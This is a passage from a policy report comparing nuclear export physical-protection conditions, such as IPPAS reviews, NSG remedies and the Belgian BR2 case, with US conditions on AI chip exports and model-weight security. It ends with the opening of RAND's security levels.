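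In the second of these, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, a nine-person team led by a Canadian spent 11 days in the country. One member was an IAEA employee, and the others came from Argentina, Australia, the Czech Republic, Japan, Poland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The team reviewed the responsible government bodies, the laws, and how regulators inspect sites and enforce the rules. It then examined the protection of one facility, a small reactor for experiments at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico.

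The team reported that the United States had a "robust" nuclear security regime. The team also made recommendations and suggestions, and identified good practices for other countries to copy. The public account gives the overall judgement but not the weaknesses behind the recommendations, because IPPAS findings are confidential.

Confidentiality makes the reviews more useful to the host because officials can show foreign experts a weak point without revealing it to thieves, embarrassing their minister or alarming a supplier. Experts from several countries may also notice habits that the staff no longer question, and they can use good ideas they see there in their own countries.

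A supplier learns much less from an IPPAS mission. The host decides whether to invite a team and need not follow its advice. An invitation is some evidence that a government takes security seriously, but it does not establish that a particular store meets INFCIRC/225. American experts often join these missions, and by 2012 NNSA had supported 45 of them in 27 countries, so some officials in supplier states know more than the public does. But they see only the countries that ask for a review. A government that turns away a supplier's team does not have to invite the IAEA's, so IPPAS may provide the least information about the sites that most worry suppliers.

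## Enforcement and what it achieved

A supplier whose officials find a broken alarm at a foreign reactor can complain, consult other suppliers, hold back the next delivery, pay for the repair or ask for the material back, but it cannot order the repair. Suppliers agreed on firm responses to a buyer that explodes a nuclear device or shuts out IAEA inspectors, but on much weaker ones to a buyer that guards its fuel badly.

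### Remedies on paper

Under paragraph 17 of the NSG guidelines, in the 2016 text circulated by the IAEA, suppliers should consult promptly if any of them believes a recipient has violated an understanding based on the guidelines. An agreement on levels of physical protection is such an understanding, so a supplier could raise a recipient's poor security under this paragraph. The suppliers would first establish whether the violation was real and how serious it was. Meanwhile, each would consider suspending its own trigger-list exports. They would then try to agree on a response, which could go as far as ending nuclear trade with the recipient.

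The more specific suspension provisions all concern safeguards. If the IAEA reports a serious breach, suppliers should consider suspending exports while the agency investigates. If the agency's board finds that a state has not complied, or that inspectors can no longer verify the state's material, the suppliers support suspension and hold an extraordinary plenary within a month. Even then, they exempt special transfers meant to keep an existing facility running safely.

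Nothing comparable starts the process when security is poor. The IAEA's board does not rule on physical protection, and the agency's peer reviews are confidential. A supplier would have to make the accusation itself, probably using what its officials saw on visits hosted by the recipient.

American law has the same gap. Agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons must give the United States a right to demand the return of its material and equipment, along with any plutonium or enriched uranium produced with them. But the right applies only if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement. American officials told GAO in 2011 that the United States had never used it. A government that had just tested a bomb would also be unlikely to return the material.

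| Remedy | What triggers it | Does poor security alone trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation under paragraph 17 | A supplier believes that a recipient broke an understanding | Yes, but the suppliers must agree on any joint response |
| Suspension under paragraph 17 after an IAEA finding | A breach of safeguards | No |
| American right to require return | A nuclear explosion or the end of safeguards | No |
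| American approval of storage sites | A partner wants to store HEU, plutonium or uranium-233 | Yes, the United States can refuse to approve the site |
| Refusal of the next export licence | A partner orders more material | Yes |

Partners may store American HEU or separated plutonium only at sites the United States has approved in advance, but officials told GAO that they had no list of approved sites other than those named in one agreement. GAO found two storage areas for such material that either failed the IAEA guidelines or looked vulnerable.

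### What a pending licence can do

The power to refuse the next shipment has probably mattered more than any other remedy. GAO identified two cases after 2000 in which a country applied for American HEU and an American team then visited the site. A team also visited a site where the stock of American plutonium was about to grow sharply. The hosts might have let the teams in anyway, but they had a good reason not to refuse while an application was pending.

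This leverage lasts only as long as the recipient needs something. It has shrunk as research reactors have stopped using American highly enriched uranium, a change the United States encouraged for other good reasons. Applications for low-enriched uranium were increasing by 2011, and teams had begun to visit the applicants before deciding on their licences.

Advice alone sometimes worked. After one visit, an American team recommended perimeter fences with sensors between them, cameras to check what had set off a sensor, and vehicle barriers. GAO's auditors later went to the site and saw a 12-foot fence going up around the building that held Category I material, with an armed guard outside. A second fence, with barbed wire and motion detectors, was under construction around the whole complex. The operator had also strengthened the central alarm station and banned private cars. Officials there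 said the visit had led their government to approve a new protection plan. GAO did not report any threat to supply in this case, so the government may have acted because it found the advice convincing.

GAO wrote that other countries agreed to improvements "under U.S. pressure", with technical and material help from the Department of Energy. It did not say whether these countries included the one whose reactor supervisor had invoked national sovereignty.

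### Belgium and the threat to stop supply

The clearest reported case of a supplier withholding material over physical protection involves BR2, the Belgian reactor that runs on American HEU. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *A terrorist group’s plot to create a radioactive ‘dirty bomb’* (2016), American officials decided in 2004 to send no more HEU until the research centre at Mol had significantly tightened its security. They doubted that the centre could respond to an attack by al-Qaeda sympathisers, because Belgium did not allow private guards to carry firearms. A year earlier, a court had convicted a man of plotting to bomb an air base 18 miles from the centre.

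Secretary of State Colin Powell raised the matter with the Belgian foreign minister. American nuclear officials also asked their French counterparts, who had armed guards at their own sites, to help persuade the Belgians.

Belgium was slow to make the upgrades. In March 2007 many were still missing, and Belgian officials blamed "unforeseen technical, budgetary, and management issues". By late 2009 they had finished some of the work and invited the Americans to a drill, in which 13 armed police units responded to five mock attackers. The American observers called it progress but wanted tougher exercises.

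The evidence for the cut-off itself is thin because it comes from one unnamed former senior American official, while leaked diplomatic cables document the complaint and the delays. Smith, an editor at the Center for Public Integrity, also wrote that Belgium resisted for years until Washington said it would stop supplying material. His article drew on the Center's own investigation, so it does not independently confirm the story. Neither account identifies a shipment that the United States held back. The United States clearly pressed Belgium hard and probably threatened to stop supply, but BR2 may never have missed a delivery.

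A long cut-off would have hurt patients as well as the reactor's operator. BR2 makes about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99 (gHale, 2026, *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel*), and hospitals use its decay product to diagnose heart disease and cancer. Belgian officials knew this and may have doubted that Washington would maintain a cut-off for long.

A supplier can also use the same leverage for unrelated aims. The Brussels Times' *Threat to the Mol reactor* described a newspaper report that the United States had again threatened BR2's supply, this time to stop European governments from strengthening the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The research centre replied that it was not involved in negotiations on the convention and saw no evidence that they would affect isotope production.

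### Paying for security

Refusing supply does little to secure a reactor whose owner cannot afford a vault. In 1993 the United States began a programme to improve security at foreign research reactors in countries that needed help. GAO reported that by August 2009 the programme had upgraded 18 of the 22 reactors on its list, in 16 countries, for about $8 million. That is roughly $440,000 per reactor, a low price for protecting material that could be used in a bomb. Some countries shared the cost, and the Czech government spent $800,000 on one reactor.

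The programme paid for reinforced vaults, motion detectors, steel doors and fortified alarm stations. It also covered reactors that ran on Russian fuel, so its purpose went beyond enforcing the conditions on American exports.

GAO's auditors visited five of the reactors and found that they generally met the IAEA guidelines. But four of them had weaknesses that could undermine the new equipment:

- At two reactors, the guards had never held an exercise with the outside police who would have to help them. One of the two had no plan for responding to an attempted theft of HEU.
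- Staff at one reactor let visitors into restricted areas without searching them, and staff at another did not search vehicles.
- One operator was not using the heavy covers made for its storage pools, though thieves would have needed a crane to lift them.
- At one reactor, nobody checked the backgrounds of people with access to nuclear material. The country also had no laws to ensure that its nuclear facilities were safe and secure.

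Most of these faults would have cost little to fix. Contractors can install a steel door in a few days, but staff have to search every visitor for as long as the material is there. The American programme had concentrated on equipment and not checked whether foreign reactors' plans and procedures met the guidelines. Its officials agreed with GAO's findings but had no specific plans to keep visiting after the last upgrades in 2010.

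Some governments refused or delayed accepting free help. One refused repeated American offers, made over nine years, to upgrade a research reactor. Another took two years to accept the money and then delayed approving the design, which left weaknesses unfixed that American officials had identified as early as 2002.

Two more governments would not accept security assistance until the United States had settled other nuclear matters with them. One was waiting for Washington to ratify a cooperation agreement that would allow it to receive American nuclear technology. These governments could set their own conditions for accepting help because the United States was so worried about their reactors.

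### Taking the material back

Removing all the highly enriched uranium (HEU) from a site ends the need to guard against its theft there. The Global Threat Reduction Initiative, which the Department of Energy set up in 2004, both improved security at vulnerable civilian sites and removed material from them. By 2011 it had taken back more than 1,240 kg of American HEU from 23 countries and Taiwan. It had also helped convert 72 HEU reactors to low-enriched fuel or confirmed that they had shut down.

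Removing the nuclear material settled some of the disputes over security. The nine-year refusal ended when all the highly enriched uranium (HEU) left the country. American officials also planned to remove the fuel from the two countries whose governments had insisted on other agreements, because they decided that new security systems would take too long given the local terrorist threat.

Removing highly enriched uranium requires the holder's consent, and the United States could not take back all it had exported. Of the 17,500 kg exported, about 12,400 kg was ineligible for return. More than 10,000 kg of this was in Germany, France and Japan, in special reactor fuels that the United States had no approved way to dispose of. Officials considered that material adequately protected.

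Rich countries were the hardest to influence. They did not qualify for American-funded upgrades, so the United States could only recommend improvements and hope that they would pay for them. White House National Security Council officials had named three high-income countries with possible weaknesses. GAO reviewed visit records and found sites in these countries that did not meet the IAEA guidelines, as well as problems with access.

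### A condition with a legal refusal behind it

BR2 is also subject to a 1992 rule, made by the US Congress, that HEU may go only to reactors whose operators have promised to convert to low-enriched uranium (LEU). This rule is easier to enforce than the duty to guard the fuel.

In 2016 BR2's operator, the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre (SCK CEN), wanted a ten-year licence for 144 kg of HEU. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that this amount would keep the reactor running for about another decade. Alan Kuperman, a nonproliferation scholar, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to limit the licence to three years. He argued that BR2 could convert to an existing uranium-silicide LEU fuel much sooner than the operator said.

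The Commission approved all the uranium in February 2017 but cut the licence to six years. It accepted that BR2 might be able to convert to silicide fuel in about 2022 or 2023. According to *Trump Era Dawns with Largest Bomb-Grade Uranium Export in Five Years* (2017), a press release from Kuperman's Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project, the Commission wrote that a shorter licence would "increase our confidence" that the export would keep meeting the law's criteria. The Commission also asked for a report at least every three years on conversion, fuel tests and how much HEU the reactor was using.

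BR2 had not converted when the six years ended. The United States approved another export licence in May 2023 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Belgian BR2 reactor prepares conversion to LEU fuel*, 2026). The operator, SCK CEN, says it tested three LEU fuel elements in the reactor in 2023. Its *BR2 uses low-enriched uranium as fuel* gave 2026 as the conversion date, but that date has slipped too.

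The operator is nevertheless close to converting the reactor. It has signed a supply contract with the French company Framatome (World Nuclear News, *Framatome to supply low-enriched fuel for Belgium's BR2 research reactor*), and in April 2026 it sent its regulator the safety case for the new fuel (Dalton, 2026, *SCK CEN Submits Safety Dossier For New Fuel*). It hopes for approval in 2027 and plans to begin converting soon afterwards, so the reactor will probably convert at least four years later than the Commission had thought possible.

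Much of the delay had technical causes. The operator can rearrange BR2's core between its seven yearly operating cycles to suit different users, so engineers had to show that the new fuel would be safe in many arrangements. More than a dozen experts from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States have worked on the conversion, which has taken over a decade. SCK CEN expects BR2 to be the first high-performance reactor to convert.

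The 1992 law had three advantages over the physical-protection condition:

- Anyone can find out whether a reactor uses HEU, so a university professor could challenge the licence in public. An outsider could hardly do the same over guards and alarms, since the details are secret.
- The operator had to justify its need for HEU again whenever a licence ran out. An assurance about security can go unexamined for decades after delivery.
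- The law made refusal the default, and the operator had to show that it qualified for an exception.

Even so, the law allows exports for as long as no suitable new fuel exists, so how long BR2 could go on using HEU depended largely on progress in developing one. The shorter licence left later exports undecided and may have encouraged the operator to keep working, but it did not set a firm end date.

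Earlier exports can weaken this kind of condition. Arms Control Today's *US shifts HEU end use terms* (2017) reports that BR2's change of fuel manufacturer left it with more American HEU on order than it needed. Some experts feared that the surplus would slow Belgium's separate effort to make medical isotopes without HEU. In another case, the Commission approved only about 3.7 kg of HEU for Belgian isotope production, roughly half of the request. According to the Exchange Monitor's *NRC Halves Shipment of HEU to Belgium for Medical Isotopes*, a French plant had turned out to hold another 3.5 kg from an earlier American export. A supplier can make such a cut only if it knows what its customers already have.

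The United States also has less influence over reactors with another source of fuel. Germany's FRM II has run since 2005 on HEU from Russia. Its operator is developing a low-enriched fuel with Framatome, but irradiation tests are not due until 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026).

### What changed, and why

The absence of known thefts since the 1970s, which is the Department of Energy's measure of success, is weak evidence of the supply condition's effect. A more useful question is what recipients changed and why, and Belgium's record is detailed enough to try to answer it.

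| Change in Belgium | Date | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Some site upgrades and an armed police drill | By late 2009 | American pressure, probably including the threat to stop supply |
| Laws on security clearances and break-ins | 2013 | Unclear |
| Removal of surplus fresh HEU and plutonium | By March 2014 | A joint pledge with the United States at the 2012 summit |
| Soldiers at nuclear sites | March 2016 | Fear of terrorism, publicity and advice from the IAEA |

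The summit pledge was part of a series of four nuclear security meetings that President Obama started in 2010. A White House statement archived by the American Presidency Project recorded that the surplus material had left Mol and a European research centre at Geel before the 2014 meeting. Belgium's entry in the Nuclear Security Summit's *National Progress Report* also described a restructuring of its whole physical-protection system. Because leaders had to report to one another on a fixed date, Belgium had a deadline that its supply agreement did not set.

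It is harder to credit the United States, as supplier, with Belgium's decision to post soldiers at its nuclear sites. The United States had complained about unarmed guards since 2004, but the Belgian regulator was still defending them in February 2016, saying that arming them would create "a false sense of security". By then, police had found secretly recorded footage of a senior researcher from Mol in the home of a man with ties to Islamic State. In March the government sent 140 soldiers to guard the sites.

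In the Center for Public Integrity's *Belgium orders immediate security upgrade its nuclear sites* (2016), a Belgian spokesman said the deployment was made because the IAEA had suggested it, the company that ran the power reactors had asked for it, and other countries had similar protection. The American complaints probably helped indirectly, because press reports about them had embarrassed the government. Belgium also maintained that its earlier arrangements already met the IAEA's standards. If so, the United States had been asking for more than the agreed standard clearly required.

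Other countries' improvements had mixed causes too. The attacks of September 2001 made nuclear theft a much more urgent concern, and the United States created its main removal programme three years later. In 2009 Obama set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material worldwide within four years. The Center for Public Integrity's *Brussels suicide bombers sought radioactive materials* (2016) reports that a panel from a coalition of non-governmental groups credited the summits with improving security but worried that cooperation would lose momentum once the meetings stopped.

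Russian-supplied reactors provide a rough comparison. Some received new vaults and alarms although no American export condition applied to their fuel, which suggests that money and fear of terrorism could improve security without one. Belgium received American fuel under a binding agreement and could pay for its own guards, but still took five years to complete part of the work. These cases are too few and too different to measure the effect of the supply condition. They suggest, however, that it worked best as a reason to start talks, and that improvements then depended on money, political attention or a delivery the recipient badly wanted.

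After four decades, the guidelines had produced little uniformity in national rules, even among the governments that ask others to meet them. According to Nuclear Threat Initiative figures that Smith cited in 2016, six NSG members had no regulations requiring armed guards at nuclear sites: the Netherlands, Italy, Argentina, Brazil, Slovakia and Spain. Sweden, another member, had ordered armed guards only that February. Countries without such regulations do not necessarily break the guidelines, because unarmed guards can be adequate if armed police arrive quickly enough.

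The gains were not permanent either. In its 2023 Nuclear Security Index, the Nuclear Threat Initiative found that conditions were getting worse in dozens of countries, for the first time since the index began in 2012. The index relies heavily on public information such as laws and treaty commitments, so it is a weaker measure of how well guards do their work.

### Divisions among the suppliers

Suppliers have more influence over a buyer when they act together, but any one of them can prevent this. Under paragraph 17, the suppliers should agree on their response to a violation, but each government or the UN Security Council decides whether to suspend trade. A buyer with one friendly supplier may therefore lose little.

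In 2008, under pressure from the United States, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards. The exception showed that they would relax even this requirement for an important partner. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the states that held out for a time. These small states had a veto because the group decides by consensus, but they could not resist a determined major supplier for long.

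Under the exception, India still had to physically protect what it bought. That condition was easier to keep because it did not affect India's weapons programme. But a recipient could reasonably conclude that a supplier willing to waive full safeguards for a strategic partnership would not end that partnership over weak physical protection.

Relations between the United States and Russia have strained the group in a different way. The two countries worked together on the original guidelines during the Cold War, and both supplied research reactors around the world. Russia stayed away from the final nuclear security summit in 2016. In March 2022 its troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, another NSG member. Paragraph 17 covers recipients that break their promises to suppliers, but it has no procedure for a supplier that attacks another member's reactors.

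The members still agree on technical changes to their control lists, but stricter rules on physical protection would be much harder to negotiate. If the United States proposed a right to inspect guards and alarms at foreign sites, Russia could block it.

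## Conditions already attached to AI chip exports

No foreign government can veto the conditions that the United States attaches to AI chip exports, whereas Russia can block a new condition in the NSG. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, sets these conditions by rule and can withdraw them just as freely. It issued three such rules between October 2024 and January 2026, and a fourth in November 2026. Most of the duties in them are diversion conditions, and almost none are safety conditions. The January 2025 rule also contained detailed security conditions, but BIS dropped it before anyone had to comply.

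### Data centres approved in advance

An exporter normally needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a country under American controls. Under the validated end user (VEU) programme, BIS approves a recipient in advance, and exporters can then supply it without individual licences. The programme originally covered only China and India. In October 2024 BIS added a category for data centres in any country where the chips needed a licence, except countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.

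BIS explained in a Federal Register notice (2024) that it wanted trusted operators to get chips quickly because AI could improve healthcare and education. But it warned that models trained on such chips could strengthen hostile armies and make it easier to develop cyberweapons or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

To apply, an operator had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers and disclose any dealings with organisations on American sanctions lists. It also had to describe its guards, access controls, cybersecurity, staff vetting and plan for handling incidents, and state how much computing power each use would need. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments assessed the application together. If they approved it, BIS sent a letter setting conditions for that operator, such as keeping out people who worked for blacklisted companies.

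The security standard was therefore in the letter, not the rule. Applicants had to show compliance with "relevant" standards from NIST, the American standards institute, but the rule did not specify which ones. BIS could ask more of a data centre in a risky location, but other suppliers and the public could not learn from the rule alone what any operator had promised.

BIS did obtain the right to on-site reviews, which American nuclear officials had thought their partners would refuse. It considered whether an applicant agreed to on-site reviews by American officials, and operators with VEU status had to allow reviews of their records on site. They also had to report twice a year on their stock of chips, their uses for them and their customers. BIS could suspend or revoke the approval. A company seeking a commercial privilege can accept inspection more easily than a government defending its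 sovereignty, although the host government could presumably still refuse American officials entry.

The American reviewers also considered whether the host government had given assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not define "safe" or connect it to any test of a model, though the word could be the beginning of a safety condition. The only subjects BIS suggested for these assurances were the country's export controls and its support for international export-control regimes, both of which concern diversion. Its announcement, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), described the aim as high standards of physical security and cybersecurity. The assurances were therefore most likely about security and diversion.

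An operator's duties could also end early, because the conditions on chips already delivered lapsed if that type of chip stopped needing a licence for the operator's country. Nuclear material, by contrast, stays under the terms of the agreement that covered its delivery. Chips lose their value much faster than plutonium does, so the lapse makes sense for the hardware, but it makes less sense for security because a thief may still want the weights of a model that the operator trained on old chips.

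### The duties in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration went much further in January 2025, in its last days, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the rule as a way to have the world's AI run "on American rails", with foreign governments and companies adopting "critical security and trust standards".

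The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the duties of approved data centres in a supplement of 19 numbered paragraphs. A company headquartered in a country on a list of favoured countries could apply for universal validated end-user (VEU) status, which would let it build data centres in many countries. A company from elsewhere could apply for national VEU status, but only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. If either government ended the arrangement, the company could lose its status. The need for this arrangement came closer than any other AI rule to the government assurance that nuclear suppliers require.

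| Duty of the operator | Kind of condition |
|---|---|
| Do not pass chips to companies in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. | Diversion |
| Keep most computing power in favoured countries, with at most 7% in any one other country (for companies from favoured countries). | Diversion |
| Do not train the most advanced models outside favoured countries without permission. | Diversion |
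| Do not let the chips support censorship, unlawful surveillance or other abuses. | Diversion |
| Guard the building, vet the staff and detect tampering with chips. | Security |
| Protect the weights of advanced models from theft. | Security |

To meet the security duties, data centres had to comply with NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, at a level consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. They also had to apply nine further controls from the catalogue. Each year an independent assessor had to certify compliance, and BIS could see the certificate. The assessor needed FedRAMP accreditation and experience of certifying a cloud provider at the High tier. BIS could therefore have obtained a yearly check of every site without sending its own officials, whereas American nuclear teams had managed about three visits a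 year.

Some of the physical requirements were more specific than those in INFCIRC/225. Server areas could not have windows, and each data centre needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion-detection system, with a response time of 15 minutes. The requirements on insiders were also stricter than those in INFCIRC/225. Operators had to run a comprehensive insider-threat programme and could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services.

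The rule required each data-centre operator to analyse for itself who might attack its site and how capable they were, whereas a nuclear operator receives a design basis threat from the state. Few companies know as much about foreign spies as a government does, so two operators could have prepared for very different attackers and both obtained a certificate.

### How the rule protected model weights

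Operators had to store the weights of the most advanced models on devices that no other organisation used. They also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface with direct or indirect access to the weights. If an interface's limit would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow interface, such as one for sending the model questions. The operator also had to secure that narrow interface against attempts to extract the model.

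Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. A thief who could take out 63 kilobytes a second would have the whole model in six months. A chatbot with a thousand simultaneous users can easily send out more than that in ordinary answers. The stricter rule would therefore have covered most busy services, and the operator would have had to make sure that the data leaving the building was answers and not pieces of the model. A fence around a reactor does a similar job more simply, because the reactor can be useful without plutonium constantly leaving the site.

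These duties did not restrict what the owner of a model chose to do with it. At the end of the supplement, BIS stated that none of the provisions prevented the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The owner could therefore have posted online a model that the operator had to protect from theft. This makes sense for a security condition, which protects the owner's control over the model. It would make little sense for a safety condition, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is no less dangerous when its owner releases it on purpose.

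The human rights provisions were the closest to a safety condition. An applicant had to show a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so. This requirement concerns the applicant's general conduct and is not clearly a security or a safety condition. An approved operator was also responsible for ensuring that its chips did not support repression, which is a diversion condition because it bans certain purposes. An operator could have met both requirements without testing whether a model was dangerous in ordinary use.

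### Withdrawal before the deadline

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule. They had a year, until January 2026, to comply with the three paragraphs that contained the core security duties.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and that its officials were not to enforce it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) recorded that BIS also promised a replacement. No data centre ever had to meet the security duties under threat of losing its chips, so there is no record of how many operators would have passed, what compliance would have cost them or whether BIS would have punished a large customer for failing. The rule is evidence that officials could write detailed security conditions for AI, but it provides no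 evidence on whether such conditions work.

Morrison Foerster's later *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and from US partners and allies as background to the withdrawal. Unlike the nuclear suppliers of the 1970s, the United States had imposed its terms alone. The protests were about the whole rule, including its limits on how many chips a country could have, so they do not show that buyers objected to the security duties in particular.

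The AI Diffusion Rule's text stayed in the regulations after enforcement ended. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, still listed the data-centre supplement in June 2026. BIS formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026, including the export classification for model weights. That classification had defined which advanced models were subject to the duties on where to train them and how to store their weights.

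### H200-class chips for China and Macau

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, if the exporter certifies that the sale meets a list of conditions. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

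The exporter makes the promises, collecting information from the recipient and vouching for it to BIS. The Chinese government gives no assurance. Nuclear suppliers, by contrast, rely mainly on the recipient's government, which can pass laws and send police. An American chip company can refuse to sell again, but it has little power over a data centre in China once the chips have arrived.

Most of the conditions are about who may use the chips. The exporter must confirm that they are not for military or intelligence users or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Renting out chips over the internet, known as infrastructure as a service, makes this harder to ensure, since a forbidden customer can use a chip without ever touching it. The exporter therefore has to:

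- obtain a description of how the recipient checks the identity of its customers, and send it to BIS;
- list the intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries;
- verify that a recipient that rents out chips will not give military or other forbidden users remote access to algorithms trained on them.

A recipient that rents out chips also may not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. The condition thus covers what people make with the chips, much as American nuclear agreements cover plutonium from an American reactor. It is still a diversion condition, because it restricts where the weights may go and does not specify how the operator must protect them from theft. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the 2026 rule has no express exemption for publishing weights. BIS did not explain whether a Chinese company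 that trained a model on rented H200 chips could release it publicly, as many Chinese developers do.

The security condition is weak. BIS wrote in the rule's summary that the recipient must have "demonstrated sufficient security procedures", but the binding text only requires the exporter to "describe the physical security" of the recipient. The rule sets no standard for that security and requires no outside audit of it. BIS may check the exporter's statements by any method it considers appropriate, and officials can refuse a licence if the description worries them.

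The rule does require independent testing, but only of the chips' performance. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test a sample of the chips. It measures their processing speed, their memory capacity and how fast they exchange data with memory and other chips. The shipment may go if the results are no higher than the figures in the application. The test checks that the exporter isn't sending a more powerful chip than BIS approved. It isn't a safety condition, because the laboratory doesn't examine the models that the recipient will train and finishes its work before the recipient has the chips.

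Other conditions protect American customers. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders in the United States and that, for a given type of chip, the computing power it sends to China and Macau is at most half of what it has shipped to American customers. These limits on supply would apply even to a perfectly secure and careful recipient.

### Remote access through third countries

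A Chinese company that was not allowed to buy American chips could also rent time on them from a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. BIS had held since a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed. The most powerful chips covered by the January rule have just under 21,000 units each, so about 570 of them would reach the threshold. Operators cannot stay below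 the threshold by spreading the work over several buildings, because BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that share resources over a network.

BIS also began to require licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it feared chips would be diverted from those countries. It exempted recipients with American headquarters or an American parent company, provided the exporter meets reporting requirements. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

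The new control still applies after the chips are delivered. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies if an operator later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, even if that operator had no part in the original sale. It therefore influences how a foreign company runs its data centre for years. But its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop people from getting round existing restrictions on access. An operator with no customers from the listed countries could have poor physical security and develop models recklessly without breaching it.

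### Bargains with the Gulf states

The United States has also negotiated terms for particular companies. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The two companies made a binding agreement, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments, to develop and deploy AI in a secure, trusted and responsible way. This promise went beyond preventing theft. But "responsible" is as vague as "safe" was in the VEU rule, and the announcement did not specify a test for models or a penalty for deploying one that failed.

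G42 made a more specific safety promise at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where it joined other developers in voluntarily committing to assess severe risks from their most advanced models. G42 did not make this commitment to a chip supplier, but a government could require chip buyers to have made one like it. NSG members similarly ask buyers of enrichment plants to have committed to the IAEA's safety standards.

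In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to strict security and reporting requirements. The announcement did not identify a security standard or mention responsible development.

American officials considered making bargains of this kind routine. A draft rule reported in early 2026 would have required advance authorisation for large clusters of chips and terms agreed between governments for the largest exports. Morrison Foerster lists neither requirement among the main changes in the November rule, in which BIS relied instead on licences for particular countries and customers.

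### Why safety conditions are missing

In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that advanced models could help people make weapons. It responded by screening who could get chips and requiring recipients to keep others out. That works against hostile users, but it does little about a trusted operator whose own model causes harm or whose ordinary customers misuse it.

The AI Diffusion Rule suggests a further reason. BIS was reluctant, at least on one point, to ask more of foreign operators than of American ones. The agency allowed approved data centres abroad to let customers use AI models over the internet, and wrote that it would prohibit this only if "equivalent restrictions" applied to computing in the United States. It could take a security standard from the rules for American government cloud services, but it had no comparable domestic standard for deciding whether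 a model was safe to deploy.

Safety conditions on chip exports have therefore hardly been tried. This does not show that recipients would reject them, because the published rules never included any. The vague promise in the G42 agreement suggests that a recipient will accept such conditions in principle when it badly wants the technology, but it does not suggest that the recipient would accept a test it might fail.

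| Instrument | Who promises | Standard | Who checks | Sanction | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 agreement, April 2024 | The companies, with assurances to both governments | General best practice | Not announced | Not announced | Security, with a general promise on safety |
| Data-centre VEU programme, October 2024 | The operator, with assurances from its government | Set in each approval letter | American officials, through reports and site reviews | Suspension or loss of approval | Diversion and security |
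| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | The operator, and in some cases its government | NIST 800-53 at the FedRAMP High level | Independent assessor every year, and BIS | Loss of approval, refusal of chips | Diversion and security |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | The two companies | Not announced | Commerce Department, through reporting | Not announced | Security |
| Rule for China and Macau, January 2026 | The exporter | Limits on chip performance, none for site security | BIS, and a laboratory for the chips | Refusal of a licence | Diversion, with weak security |
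| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | The licence applicant | Threshold for computing power | BIS | Refusal of a licence, restrictions on future exports | Diversion |

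## Whether the model works for AI security conditions

A supplier that wants foreign data centres to protect model weights the way reactors protect highly enriched uranium needs the tools that nuclear suppliers use: graded categories, an outside standard, a duty on the host's government, a written assurance, site visits and leverage. Some version of each exists for AI, though most are drafts or unpublished terms. A more fundamental problem is that governments designed the nuclear tools for material that a thief has to carry away, whereas a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place.

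### An outside standard in the making

The closest equivalent to INFCIRC/225 for model weights began with *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. The report defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop, and listed the measures that experts thought each level would need.

| Level | Attacker the operator should be able to stop | Examples of measures |
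|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
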